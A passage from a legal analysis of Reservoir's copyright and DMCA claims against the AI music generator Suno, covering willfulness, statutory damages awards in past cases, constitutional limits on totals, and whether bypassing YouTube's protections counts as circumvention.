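Statements made after the labels sued Suno in June 2024 carry less weight. That August, Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, wrote in a blog post that "learning is not infringing". He may have believed this all along, but the lawsuit gave Suno a strong reason to say it.

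Internal messages could help either side. The record companies' evidence against Cox included an employee's email cursing the DMCA. In *Kadrey*, the plaintiffs obtained a message in which a Meta engineer wrote that torrenting from a company laptop "doesn't feel right". Jurors tend to remember such lines, but an uneasy engineer may be wrong about the law and may not speak for the people who made the decision.

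Suno's communications with its lawyers are normally privileged, so Reservoir can't see them. But if Suno tells the jury that its lawyers approved the training, to show that any infringement wasn't willful, it gives up the privilege on that subject. Reservoir can then read everything the lawyers wrote about it, including any warnings.

The Ninth Circuit applied this rule in the second appeal of *Columbia Pictures v. Krypton Broadcasting* (2001), the case about television episodes. The stations' owner, C. Elvin Feltner, had cited the privilege when Columbia's lawyers asked how he interpreted his licenses. The trial judge therefore barred him from arguing that he had relied on legal advice, and the Ninth Circuit agreed. Suno's founders could try to testify that they believed in fair use without mentioning lawyers. But if the belief came from lawyers, Reservoir will argue that the founders have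 put the advice at issue.

### Earlier and later copying

Jurors have to assess Suno's state of mind at the time of the copying. In *Halo Electronics v. Pulse Electronics* (2016), a patent case, the Supreme Court said that culpability generally depends on what the defendant knew when it acted. If the same approach applies in copyright, Suno can't use rulings from 2025 to prove what it believed in 2023, though it can still cite them as evidence that such a belief was reasonable.

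| When Suno copied the song | In Suno's favor | In Reservoir's favor |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2024 | No court had decided whether training generative AI was fair use, and Google had won its case over copying whole books | Suno copied whole songs without licenses to make a product that generates songs |
| June 2024 to June 2025 | There was still no such decision | The labels had sued Suno, and in February 2025 Bibas rejected Ross's fair use defense |
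| After June 2025 | Alsup and Chhabria had found training to be fair use | Alsup had rejected the defense for pirated library copies, and Chhabria had explained how market dilution could defeat it |

Suno's early copying is generally easier to excuse, because the law was unsettled and nobody had yet sued the company. But the later rulings didn't all go against AI companies. From June 2025, Suno had stronger legal authority for its views on training than before, though it had less excuse for being careless about where it got the songs.

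Judges have since given Suno further warning about downloading from YouTube. In the labels' first suit, the court found it plausible that Suno had broken the law by getting around YouTube's "rolling cipher", which scrambles the addresses of media files. The court in a class action by independent musicians adopted the same reasoning, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026). These rulings alone don't make later downloads willful, because they let the claims proceed without deciding whether the claims were true. Still, an executive who approved more downloads after reading the rulings would have had to explain why the risk was worth taking.

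A German court has also ruled against Suno, in a case that the collecting society GEMA brought on behalf of songwriters and publishers. The court applied German law, which has no general fair use defense like the American one, so the ruling is little help in judging whether Suno's view of American law was reasonable. The facts of the case may matter more. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* quotes its lawyer as saying that the case had shown AI systems storing "almost complete works". If the evidence showed this about Suno's own models, Suno would find it harder after the ruling to claim it didn't know they could retain songs.

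Later copying could especially help Reservoir because section 504(c) combines the infringements of a song into a single award, and the maximum for that award rises if "infringement was committed willfully". The natural reading is that one willful infringement raises the song's maximum to $150,000, even if Suno copied it innocently a year or two earlier. Reservoir will therefore want to show that Suno used its songs again for recent models such as version 5.5.

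Suno could respond that it had already collected the older songs and only kept using them under the same view of the law. *Evergreen* supports that response if the view remained reasonable. If the jury disagreed, it would have to decide which songs Suno had copied again.

If the jury found willful copying of 400 songs and ordinary infringement of the other 650, Reservoir could recover at most $60 million for the first group and $19.5 million for the second, or $79.5 million altogether. The jury is more likely to reach the same conclusion about almost every song, because Suno collected them in bulk and Reservoir will use much the same evidence for all of them.

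## How a jury chooses the sum, and what limits it

A jury that found willfulness could award $150,000 per song but would not have to. If it thought Suno had been reckless but had done Reservoir little harm, it could find willfulness for all 1,050 songs and still award only $750 per song, or $787,500 in total.

Courts have awarded very different amounts against the same willful infringer. MCA and Columbia each sued C. Elvin Feltner, who owned the television stations in the *Krypton* case. In MCA's suit, the trial judge found willfulness but awarded only $10,000 per airing. The Eleventh Circuit noted in *MCA Television v. Feltner* (1996) that this amount hadn't required a finding of willfulness. In Columbia's suit, another judge also found willfulness and awarded $20,000 per episode, then the maximum for ordinary infringement. A jury later awarded Columbia $72,000 per episode.

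In a 2019 study of federal copyright cases, the law professor Ben Depoorter reported that most plaintiffs allege willfulness but courts rarely find it. Part of the gap exists because most cases settle before anyone decides the question, so the study is a poor guide to Reservoir's chances at trial. But because the allegation is so common, it is weak evidence that Suno infringed willfully.

### The right to a jury

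Either side in a copyright suit can have a jury decide everything relevant to an award of statutory damages, including the amount. The Supreme Court held in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television* (1998) that this right comes from the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury in traditional suits for damages. It does not come from Section 504(c), which refers to what "the court" considers just, because the Court concluded that Congress had meant the judge. Justice Clarence Thomas found that juries had set damages in copyright cases since the eighteenth century. Before Congress passed the first federal copyright law, Massachusetts had a range of £5 to £3,000, proportionally three times as wide as the present one.

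After Feltner won the right to a jury trial, the jury awarded Columbia $31.68 million for 440 infringements, $22.9 million more than the $8.8 million the judge had awarded. Feltner then argued that nobody could collect statutory damages until Congress rewrote the statute to provide for juries. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc. v. Krypton Broadcasting of Birmingham, Inc.* (2001). It also held that the award was not excessive, because $72,000 per work was within the statutory range and Feltner's stations had broadcast 415 of the 440 works after Columbia sued. The maximum for willful infringement was then $100,000 per work, so the jury had awarded 72 percent of the maximum. The same percentage of the current maximum would bring Reservoir $113.4 million.

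If Reservoir demands a jury, Suno can't insist that a judge choose the amount. The judge may still decide some issues that affect the total. In Feltner's case, for example, the judge decided how many works there were because the parties didn't dispute the underlying facts.

Reservoir may see the jury's figures for both statutory and actual damages before it chooses between them. Judges in the Ninth Circuit often have reason to let the jury assess both, and the parties in *Feltner* agreed that the owner could choose after a verdict on actual damages.

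### What the jurors hear

As Brady, Germano and Sprigman (2022) point out in *Statutory Damages*, the statute has no criteria for choosing an amount within the range. Courts have supplied some. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction, *Copyright—Damages—Statutory Damages*, gives jurors six things they may consider:

- the revenue the owner lost
- the profits the infringer earned
- the need to deter future infringement
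- the need to penalize the infringer
- the circumstances of the infringement
- whether the infringement was intentional

The instruction doesn't rank these factors, and jurors don't have to explain how they got from them to a dollar amount.

Suno will probably emphasize how little revenue Reservoir lost. Reservoir's songs were still earning money from streaming, films and cover versions after Suno copied them, and the fee for training on one song among millions may be small. Suno could also argue that it made no profit, if it has spent its revenue on growth. Reservoir could point to the money Suno saved by not buying licenses, since the Ninth Circuit has approved of counting an infringer's "expenses saved".

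Suno can argue that it now trains on licensed music and needs no further deterrent, but jurors can also consider whether an award would deter other companies. If AI companies could copy a catalog and later pay what a license would have cost, few would ask permission first.

Intent can hurt Suno twice, first by raising the maximum and then by giving jurors a reason to go closer to it.

The list doesn't include the number of works or the total. A juror might consider $50,000 per song moderate, since it is a third of the maximum, without considering that it comes to $52.5 million. Suno will want the jury to hear the total, and it could ask the judge to add it to the list. The Eighth Circuit has offered some support for this. In a file-sharing case over 24 recordings, it wrote that jurors faced with 1,000 might well have considered the number of recordings and the size of the total.

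Jurors will also hear the $150,000 maximum, which may make lower amounts seem modest. The First Circuit rejected a request from Joel Tenenbaum, a student who lost a file-sharing case, for a new trial at which the jury wouldn't learn the maximum and would hear that three times the minimum was a proportionate award.

### What Congress wanted the range to do

Congress has used statutory damages both to compensate owners and to discourage infringement. The leading Supreme Court decision on these purposes is *F.W. Woolworth v. Contemporary Arts* (1952). The Woolworth store chain had made a profit of about $900 by selling copies of a small statue of a cocker spaniel. The Court upheld an award of $5,000, the usual maximum under the 1909 act. It reasoned that infringers who only had to hand over their profits would have little reason not to infringe. A court could therefore impose damages even for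 "uninjurious and unprofitable" infringement.

The 1976 act kept both purposes and gave courts more room between the minimum and the maximum. Congress doubled the amounts in 1988, as the United States prepared to join the Berne Convention, to give owners a stronger reason to register their works. It raised them again in 1999 in response to the internet. The House report predicted more than 200 million internet users by the turn of the century and said that many infringers did not consider the existing penalties "a real threat".

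Congress was thinking about people who copied music and films with home computers, not companies that trained models on millions of songs. But on each of these occasions it could have limited the total for a defendant who infringed many works, and it didn't. Today's claims are so large because computers make it easy to copy a thousand works at once, not because the amount per work is higher. Consumer prices have risen more than fivefold since 1976, while the willful maximum has only tripled, so $150,000 is worth less now than $50,000 was then.

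### What juries have awarded

Record companies sued Jammie Thomas-Rasset of Minnesota over 24 recordings she shared on the file-sharing program KaZaA. The first jury awarded $9,250 per song and the second awarded $80,000, although the companies presented substantially the same evidence at both trials, according to the Eighth Circuit in *Capitol Records, Inc. v. Jammie Thomas-Rasset* (2012). At the second trial, she suggested that her children or former boyfriend might be responsible, which may have annoyed the jurors. A third jury, which had to decide only the amount, chose $62,500 per song.

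The jury in *Sony BMG Music Entertainment v. Joel Tenenbaum* awarded $22,500 for each of thirty songs, according to the First Circuit's 2013 decision. Tenenbaum had shared music from 1999 to at least 2007 despite warnings from his father, his college and the record companies, and had lied about it during the lawsuit.

The awards against the internet providers Grande and Cox covered far more works. The Grande jury's $46.8 million came to $33,333 for each of 1,403 recordings, according to Complete Music Update (2024). Stohr (2026), in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*, puts the $1 billion verdict against Cox at almost $100,000 per infringement. Bloomberg Law's case summary (2026) gives the number of works as 10,017, so the award was about $99,830 per work.

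Juries gave high awards per work in two smaller Ninth Circuit cases. In *New Form, Inc. v. Tekila Films, Inc.* (2009), a jury awarded $1,312,500 for fifteen Mexican films. In a case over Kraig Kast's website, a jury awarded $450,000 for three photographs, as the Ninth Circuit later recounted in *Erickson Productions, Inc. v. Kraig Kast*.

The table shows what each award per work would come to for Reservoir's 1,050 songs.

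| Case and verdict | Works | Per work | For 1,050 works | What happened to the award |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| *Thomas-Rasset*, first jury (2007) | 24 | $9,250 | $9.7 million | The trial judge ordered a new trial, but the Eighth Circuit restored the amount in 2012 |
| *Tenenbaum* (2009) | 30 | $22,500 | $23.6 million | The First Circuit upheld it in 2013 |
| *Grande* (2022) | 1,403 | $33,333 | $35 million | The Fifth Circuit ordered a new trial on damages in 2024, and the Supreme Court vacated that judgment in 2026 |
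| *Thomas-Rasset*, third jury (2010) | 24 | $62,500 | $65.6 million | The trial judge cut it to $2,250 per song |
| *Feltner* (1999) | 440 | $72,000 | $75.6 million | The Ninth Circuit upheld it in 2001 |
| *Thomas-Rasset*, second jury (2009) | 24 | $80,000 | $84 million | The trial judge cut it to $2,250 per song, and the companies chose a new trial |
| *New Form* | 15 | $87,500 | $91.9 million | The Ninth Circuit upheld it in 2009 |
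| *Cox* (2019) | 10,017 | $99,830 | $104.8 million | The Fourth Circuit threw it out in 2024, and the Supreme Court held in 2026 that Cox was not liable |
| *Erickson* | 3 | $150,000 | $157.5 million | The Ninth Circuit threw out the finding of willfulness in 2019 |

If applied to Reservoir's songs, the difference between the per-song awards of Thomas-Rasset's first two juries would come to more than $74 million. Neither Reservoir nor Suno can predict from past verdicts which kind of jury they will get.

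Appeals courts overturned the damages awards in both *Grande* and *Cox* for reasons other than the amount per work. In *Grande*, the Fifth Circuit objected to how the trial judge counted songs from the same album. In *Cox*, the Fourth Circuit ordered a new trial on damages after rejecting one of the two grounds for holding Cox liable, according to *Cox Communications Secures Historic Supreme Court Victory in Internet Copyright Case* (2026), published by Orrick, Cox's law firm. The two verdicts are still some evidence of what jurors will award when a case covers many works.

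Juries seem most willing to award the full $150,000 when there are only a few works. The music publisher Bridgeport received it for a single song that the Notorious B.I.G. sampled on *Ready to Die*, according to GW Law. But a large number of works doesn't guarantee a low amount for each, as the Cox verdict shows.

Most of the defendants in the table had no plausible claim that their own or their users' copying was lawful. Two older cases are closer to Reservoir's because each involved a music company that had argued fair use and lost. In one, *MP3.com*, Judge Jed Rakoff found willfulness and announced that he would award $25,000 per CD. Samuelson and Wheatland's *Statutory Damages in Copyright Law* (2009) puts the number of CDs at about 4,700, for a potential total of nearly $118 million. The company then settled, and the court entered a judgment of $53.4 million.

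The other is *Zomba Enterprises v. Panorama Records* (2007), in which a publisher sued a karaoke company over 26 compositions. The trial court found willfulness and awarded $31,000 for each, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the total of $806,000.

At the amounts in these two cases, Reservoir would get $26.3 million or $32.6 million, about a fifth of its headline figure or less. The lower total may be too high, because Rakoff's $25,000 covered a whole CD, not a single song. However, judges rather than juries chose both amounts, and neither company was valued at anything close to Suno's $5.4 billion.

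### The judge's power to reduce an award

A trial judge who thinks a verdict is far too high can order a remittitur, which gives the plaintiff a choice between a smaller award and a new trial. After Thomas-Rasset's second trial, Judge Michael Davis called the $1.92 million award shocking and offered the record companies $54,000. They chose a third trial instead, and the jury awarded them $1.5 million.

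Suno could therefore win a remittitur and still face another jury with the same range to choose from. But a second trial would be slow and expensive for both sides, so Reservoir might accept a reduced award if it were large enough.

The Ninth Circuit has made it hard to challenge a verdict within the range. In Feltner's case, it would have overturned the trial judge's refusal to order a new trial only if the judge had abused his discretion. In New Form's case, the film company complained that the award was out of proportion to the actual loss. The court replied, in a passage that *New Form, Inc. v. Tekila* reproduces, that statutory damages don't have to be "tethered to actual damages". The decision in New Form's case isn't binding precedent, but it follows from the older ones.

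Suno would do better to persuade the trial judge to reduce the verdict before turning to an appeals court, which may hesitate to overrule the judge whether the judge reduced the verdict or left it alone.

### The constitutional limit

The Due Process Clause sets an outer limit on statutory damages, though awards seldom reach it. The test comes from *St. Louis Railway v. Williams* (1919). An Arkansas railroad had overcharged two passengers by 66 cents each. State law set a penalty of $50 to $300 per overcharge, and each passenger won $75. The Supreme Court upheld the awards, holding that a penalty violates due process only if it is so harsh that it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable".

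Each passenger had received about 114 times the overcharge. The Court accepted this because a legislature can base a penalty on the harm to the public instead of the loss to the person who collects it.

Defendants in copyright cases would prefer that courts use the test for punitive damages, which a jury can add to compensation in order to punish. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was and how the punitive award compares with both the harm and the civil penalties for similar conduct. The Court later indicated that punitive damages of more than four times the compensation may be close to the constitutional line. If courts applied this test here and a training license was worth $500 per song, they would compare that $500 with an award of $150,000, which is 300 times as large.

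Trial judges in both file-sharing cases reduced the awards to $2,250 per song, three times the minimum. Nancy Gertner, Tenenbaum's first judge, relied on *Gore*. The appeals courts reversed both reductions and held that *Williams* supplied the right test.

They gave similar reasons. The punitive damages test is meant to protect defendants who had no warning of how much they might have to pay, whereas section 504(c) states the amounts. Comparing statutory damages with the harm makes little sense because Congress created them for cases in which the harm is hard to measure. Comparing them with civil penalties for the same conduct doesn't help either, because the statutory damages are those penalties.

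The last reason is hard to answer. The first is weaker than it looks, since a range of $750 to $150,000 per song gives a company only a rough warning of what it may owe. The second depends on the evidence, because a court could compare the award with Reservoir's loss if Suno's license agreements allow a reasonable estimate of it. But *Williams* would still be a problem for Suno, because the Court refused to tie the penalty to the 66-cent overcharge even though the overcharge was easy to measure.

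Thomas-Rasset asked the Supreme Court to take her case. The Justice Department opposed the request in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, and the Court declined in 2013. The Eighth Circuit had applied the *Williams* test and found that $222,000 passed it. The EFF, a digital rights group that had supported her, overstates that ruling when it says the court held that the Constitution doesn't limit statutory damages in copyright cases.

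The court also left open whether a multimillion-dollar award against a noncommercial infringer would be constitutional. Thomas-Rasset had argued that if $9,250 per song was constitutional, the companies could have sued over 1,000 songs and collected $9.25 million from her. The court replied that the total matters as well as the amount per work, and that it would consider such an award if a jury ever returned one. Reservoir has sued over almost exactly 1,000 songs, but Suno is a business, and the court was referring to noncommercial infringers.

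### When a lawful amount becomes an unlawful total

In *Wakefield v. ViSalus, Inc.* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that total statutory damages can violate due process even if the amount for each violation does not. ViSalus had made 1,850,440 automated calls without proper consent. Federal law set minimum damages of $500 per call, so the company owed $925 million. The trial judge had thought he only needed to decide whether $500 was constitutional for one call.

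Judge Richard Tallman gave two main reasons. *Williams* requires some proportion between the penalty and the offense, and a total can be out of proportion just as a single penalty can. Adding up thousands of awards can also change their purpose, because an amount that compensates one person and gives them a reason to sue may do little except punish once it is multiplied enough times.

But Tallman wrote that a total would fail the test "only very rarely". Congress can choose to punish, and it can also choose to limit totals. To decide whether a case is extreme enough, a trial judge should consider seven factors from *Six Mexican Workers v. Arizona Citrus Growers*, a 1990 decision about farm workers. These include the amount each plaintiff would receive, the total, the defendant's culpability, awards in similar cases, and whether the violations were substantive or technical.

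The Ninth Circuit sent the case back for the trial judge to apply the factors, which would have given other courts an example to follow. Instead, as Klotz (2024) explains in *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue*, the judge decided in February 2024 to wait and see how many people claimed their money. He thought a constitutional problem was unlikely if no more than 15 percent did. That would have meant a payment of up to $139 million, but he didn't explain why this amount would be acceptable.

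The Ninth Circuit was no more specific in *Montera v. Premier Nutrition* (2024), a class action over false claims about a drink for joint pain. The trial judge had awarded $8.3 million in statutory damages instead of the $91 million the plaintiffs wanted. The appeals court told him to reconsider the amount under the *Wakefield* factors but did not say whether the award was reasonable, according to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Gives Plaintiffs Second Chance at $91 Million* (2024).

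### Whether $157.5 million would survive

If a jury awarded Reservoir the full $157.5 million, Suno's best argument under *Wakefield* would be that the money would go to three related companies, while the $925 million award against ViSalus was for a large class of people, at $500 per call. Reservoir's award would also be about five times the $31.68 million in *Feltner*, the largest total in the table that an appeals court has upheld in a similar case.

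The other factors mostly favor Reservoir. By that point, the jury would have found that Suno knowingly or recklessly copied more than a thousand songs. Copying is the main thing copyright law forbids, so Suno could hardly call the violation technical. It might have a better case if the court held that training was fair use and only the downloads infringed. Suno could then argue that it would have owed nothing if it had obtained the same songs differently, and that $150,000 is a lot for a file that costs $1.29.

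The difference between the two statutes could help either side. The law in *Wakefield* set a minimum of $500 per call, so once the jury had counted the calls, a court could lower the total only by holding it unconstitutional. In Reservoir's case the jury could go as low as $750 per song. Reservoir will say that Congress already guarded against excessive totals by letting juries choose the amount. Suno will say that Congress never required $157.5 million, so a judge who reduces it is correcting the jury, not overruling Congress.

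Suno can also point out that *Six Mexican Workers* itself involved a statute that set a range of damages, and that the Ninth Circuit found the award too high even though it was within that range. But a judge had chosen that award, and Congress hadn't intended that statute's damages to punish.

In *Williams* (1919), the Supreme Court accepted awards of 114 times the loss. Reservoir's maximum of $150,000 per song would match that multiple if an ordinary training license would have cost about $1,320 per song, but it would be 3,000 times the loss if the license would have cost $50. The Court didn't set 114 as a limit, and it was considering awards of $75. Still, a judge would probably find it easier to uphold the full amount if Reservoir had good evidence that licenses were expensive.

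A court in the Ninth Circuit would more likely uphold $157.5 million than strike it down on constitutional grounds, at least if the jury had strong evidence of deliberate copying. It would have no close precedent for either decision. Suno has a better chance of avoiding that sum earlier in the case, by persuading the jury to award less or the trial judge to order a remittitur.

### The argument over proportionality

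Samuelson and Wheatland argue that awards are often arbitrary and inconsistent, and sometimes grossly excessive. Other law professors, including Oren Bracha and Talha Syed, have criticized the remedy too. The three Thomas-Rasset verdicts are hard to explain unless awards are arbitrary, and an appeals court that only checks whether an award is within the range will do little to make such verdicts more consistent.

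Critics also object that awards have little to do with harm. The EFF calculated that the $9,250 per song awarded against Thomas-Rasset was more than 4,000 times the actual damages, because the songs sold for perhaps $2 or less. This comparison somewhat understates the harm, since she had offered the songs to every other KaZaA user and nobody could tell how many had copied them from her. Still, even an award near the bottom of the willful range can be thousands of times the price of a copied song.

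Defenders of statutory damages answer that Congress created them because harm is hard to prove. Reservoir can't easily show how much a generated song reduced the earnings of "Lush Life", and if it had to prove the loss on each of 1,050 songs, the lawsuit might cost more than it could recover. If owners got nothing for losses they couldn't prove, the infringers whose effects were hardest to trace would benefit.

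They also argue that making an infringer pay only the license fee would reward infringement. Suppose an AI company expects to pay for one in ten of the songs it copies, because the other owners never find out or never sue. If courts charged it only the ordinary fee for those songs, it would save 90 percent of its licensing costs by copying without permission. Charging ten times the fee for each would remove the saving.

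This argument is sound, but it supports a particular multiple of the license fee, not any amount a jury likes. The labels' two suits and Reservoir's cover about 62,000 works between them. If Suno copied two million recordings, those works are about 3 percent of the total, and damages of roughly 32 times the license fee would make up for the songs nobody sued over. An award of $150,000 per song would then be right if an ordinary license cost about $4,600. If Suno copied ten million recordings, the license fee needed to justify $150,000 would fall to about $930. Other lawsuits would lower the multiple and raise that fee.

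AI training sharpens the disagreement because a company can copy a million songs by running one program. Critics would say that the company's guilt comes from one decision and doesn't grow in proportion to the number of songs. A company that copied ten songs after a publisher had refused permission might deserve a higher penalty per song than one that copied ten thousand under a mistaken theory of fair use. Under the rule of one award per work, the total reflects this difference only if the jury lowers the amount per song.

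Publishers can reply that each song has its own writers, who are owed money whether or not Suno copied anyone else's work. If the award per song shrank as the list grew, a company could reduce what it owed each songwriter by copying from more of them. This is a good argument for making total damages rise with the number of songs, but a weaker one for $150,000 per song, because paying each writer several times a fair license fee would also address the publishers' concern.

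Klotz, a lawyer at O'Melveny & Myers, thinks courts should draw on the punitive damages cases and decide early whether a potential total is constitutional. He worries that companies settle weak claims because they can't risk a maximum award. An early ruling would be difficult in Reservoir's case because the parties don't yet know how many songs qualify, whether Suno was willful or what amount a jury would choose.

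Congress could settle the matter more simply by capping the total, as it has in some other laws. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act limits the statutory damages a class can recover from a debt collector to $500,000 or 1 percent of the collector's net worth, whichever is less. Copyright owners would resist a cap that low, with some reason, because a company of Suno's size could easily afford $500,000 for the use of every song on the internet.

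## Separate claims for bypassing protections and removing credits

Reservoir's other two counts are under the DMCA, which Congress passed in 1998 to deal with digital copying. One is for Suno allegedly bypassing technical protections, which section 1201 forbids. The other is for allegedly removing copyright management information, such as a song's title, writers and owner, which section 1202 forbids. Together they account for $28.875 million of the $186.375 million Reservoir wants.

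The amounts come from section 1203(c), printed in the US Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*. The table compares the three counts.

| | Copyright infringement | Bypassing protections | Removing credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual range | $750 to $150,000 per work | $200 to $2,500 per act | $2,500 to $25,000 per violation |
| Must the owner have registered in time? | Yes | No | No |
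| Is fair use a defense? | Yes | Probably not | Indirectly |
| State of mind the owner must prove | None, but willfulness for more than $30,000 | None | Intentional removal, and reason to know it would help or hide infringement |
| Reservoir's maximum | $157.5 million | $2.625 million | $26.25 million |

If Reservoir proved that Suno removed the credits from all 1,050 songs, the award would normally be at least $2.625 million, more than three times the ordinary minimum for infringing the same songs. A judge can reduce DMCA damages, even to nothing, if the defendant proves that it didn't know and had no reason to believe it was breaking the law. The judge can also triple them if the defendant violates either section again within three years of losing.

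### What a court might count

Unlike section 504(c), which limits an owner to one award per work, section 1203(c) sets damages for each "act of circumvention" and each violation of section 1202. It has no rule for counting either. Reservoir assumes one act and one violation per song in its totals.

Suno could argue for counting far fewer acts. If an engineer started one program that collected every file on a list, that was arguably one act, for which Suno would owe at most $2,500. But the labels allege that YouTube scrambles the address of each media file, so the program would have had to bypass that protection again for every file.

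Reservoir could argue for a higher count of violations, because one composition can have many recordings. The publisher of "Christmas in the Trenches" received only one copyright award for eight cover versions, but downloading eight files could be eight acts of circumvention. The last row of the table covers the case where Suno took ten recordings of each song.

| What the court counts | Number | Maximum for bypassing | Maximum for removing credits |
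|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The whole collection | 1 | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| Each song, as Reservoir does | 1,050 | $2.625 million | $26.25 million |
| Each recording | 10,500 | $26.25 million | $262.5 million |

If violations are counted the last way, the claim for removing credits would be worth more than the copyright claim. Reservoir may have chosen one violation per song because it doesn't yet know how many files Suno took.

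Courts have put some limits on how plaintiffs count violations. In *McClatchey v. Associated Press* (2007), a photographer accused the news agency of sending her picture to its subscribers without her copyright information. A federal court in Pennsylvania allowed at most one award because the agency had distributed the picture once, regardless of how many subscribers received it. By that reasoning, Reservoir could count each of Suno's downloads as a separate violation, but not each person who later used the model.

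A recent default judgment suggests how large the sums can get. Judge Jed Rakoff awarded Spotify $300 million against a group that had scraped 86 million audio files, according to Tech Newsday's *Anna's Archive ordered to pay $322M over Spotify scraping case*. At $2,500 per act of circumvention, that would cover 120,000 acts, though the court also found a breach of contract. The group never responded to the lawsuit, so nobody argued for a lower count.

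Reservoir also has to prove how Suno obtained each song. Proof that Suno scraped lyrics from Genius, for example, wouldn't show that it bypassed a barrier on YouTube.

### Whether YouTube's barrier controls access

The DMCA distinguishes between access controls, which keep people from reaching a work, and copy controls, which let people see or hear a work but stop them from copying it. Section 1201(a) forbids bypassing an access control. The DMCA doesn't forbid bypassing a copy control, but it does forbid selling tools designed to bypass either kind. The US Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* notes that someone who bypasses a copy control to copy a work may still be infringing the copyright. If Suno showed that YouTube's barrier was only a copy control, it would defeat this part of the DMCA claim but not the main copyright count.

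In response to the labels' written questions, Suno said in May 2025 that it had downloaded audio from YouTube. The labels asked to add a circumvention claim to their first suit. Suno objected, arguing that anyone can play music on YouTube for free and that YouTube's barrier only stops people from saving the files.

Suno relied on *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a case about printer software. Lexmark's printers ran an authentication check on toner cartridges, but anyone who bought a printer could read the software directly from its memory. The Sixth Circuit held that the check didn't control access to the software, just as a lock on the back door doesn't control access to a house with an unlocked front door.

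The labels preferred cases about encrypted DVDs. In *Disney v. VidAngel* (2017), VidAngel used its own software to decrypt and copy movie discs. It argued that the encryption wasn't an access control because it could have played the discs on a licensed player. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because permission to decrypt a disc with a licensed player didn't cover decrypting it by other means.

Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, found the DVD cases closer than *Lexmark* and allowed the claim. He pointed out that, on Suno's reasoning, DVD encryption would stop being an access control if the studios gave away a free player with every disc. He thought *Lexmark* would apply only if people could reach the music without going through the barrier, which they can't do if YouTube's own player has to get through it every time someone presses play.

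Saylor left open the factual questions of how the YouTube player and Suno's download tools each obtain a file. If the tools use a key that YouTube issues, Suno may not have circumvented anything. That is probably Suno's best argument, but *VidAngel* weakens it. VidAngel also argued that it had been given the key, and the Ninth Circuit answered that only authorized players had been given it. That decision binds the judge in Reservoir's case but not Saylor.

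Other judges have let similar claims proceed:

- Hellerstein (2026), in *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, refused to dismiss Sony's circumvention claim against Suno's rival Udio. He said the complaint didn't explain the technology well enough for him to classify it.
- In May 2026 Hellerstein ruled the same way for independent musicians, who accused Udio of getting past protections on both YouTube and Spotify, according to MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026).
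- Saylor let independent musicians pursue their claim against Suno two days after his ruling for the labels, as Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artists' proposed class action against Suno* reports.
- Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi, who sits in the federal district where Reservoir sued, allowed a claim over clips that someone had taken from YouTube for reaction videos, according to Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026).

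These rulings support Reservoir less than their number suggests. Two judges decided all four claims against Suno and Udio, and in every ruling they assumed that the plaintiffs' account of the technology was true. Hellerstein also noted that the Second Circuit was considering related questions in *Yout v. RIAA*, an appeal by a service that saves audio from YouTube. He said the parties could raise the Second Circuit's decision later.

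Reservoir also accuses Suno of getting past paywalls outside YouTube. A paywall is easier to describe as an access control because it keeps out people who haven't paid. But Saylor noted that using a valid password without permission generally isn't circumvention. If Suno's engineers opened ordinary accounts and broke the terms of service, Reservoir might have a contract argument but no claim under section 1201.

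Some protections don't qualify under section 1201. In Gerencia 360 Music's suit, Reservoir's lawyers listed robots.txt restrictions among the measures that Suno allegedly bypassed. A robots.txt file lists the parts of a website that automated programs are asked to avoid, but doesn't block them. In December 2025 a court dismissed a claim that OpenAI had violated section 1201 by ignoring such files, because they are "merely requests", according to *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025).

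If Reservoir wins the argument about access, fair use probably won't protect Suno on the circumvention claim. Section 1201(c) preserves fair use as a defense "to copyright infringement", and circumvention is a separate violation. The Ninth Circuit held in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010) that bypassing an access control is illegal even if no infringement follows. The court didn't decide whether fair use could excuse the bypassing. Reservoir could therefore lose its entire $157.5 million copyright claim and still recover up to $2.625 million for circumvention.

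### Removing a song's credits

To win its claim about the credits, Reservoir has to prove that Suno removed them intentionally and knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that doing so would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" infringement.

The Ninth Circuit interpreted the second requirement strictly in *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018). Two photographers took pictures of homes for real estate agents, who uploaded the pictures to property listing services. CoreLogic's software removed embedded data, which could include the photographer's name, from the image files. The photographers said this made infringement easier because someone who found a picture might not know whose it was.

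The court ruled for CoreLogic because the photographers had no evidence, such as a pattern of earlier infringements, that the company knew or had reason to know that the missing credits were likely to lead to infringement. Missing credits could always help an infringer, so the second requirement would mean nothing if that possibility were enough. The photographers had also never used the embedded data to catch an infringer.

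Reservoir has a better case than the photographers in one respect, because it accuses Suno of removing credits during its own copying, while CoreLogic's software processed pictures for agents who had permission to post them. If Suno's copying was infringement, Reservoir wouldn't have to show that Suno foresaw infringement by someone else. But Reservoir still has to connect the missing credits to the infringement. Suno could argue that it would have trained on "Ring of Fire" in the same way with June Carter's name attached.

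The publishers suing Anthropic over lyrics at first had similar difficulties with their claim over removed credits. Judge Eumi Lee dismissed it and two other claims in March 2025 because the publishers' allegations were insufficient, according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*. The publishers then added details about how Anthropic had prepared its training text, alleging that it had compared programs for extracting text from web pages and preferred one that was better at leaving out copyright notices. Lee let the revised claim proceed in October 2025, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025).

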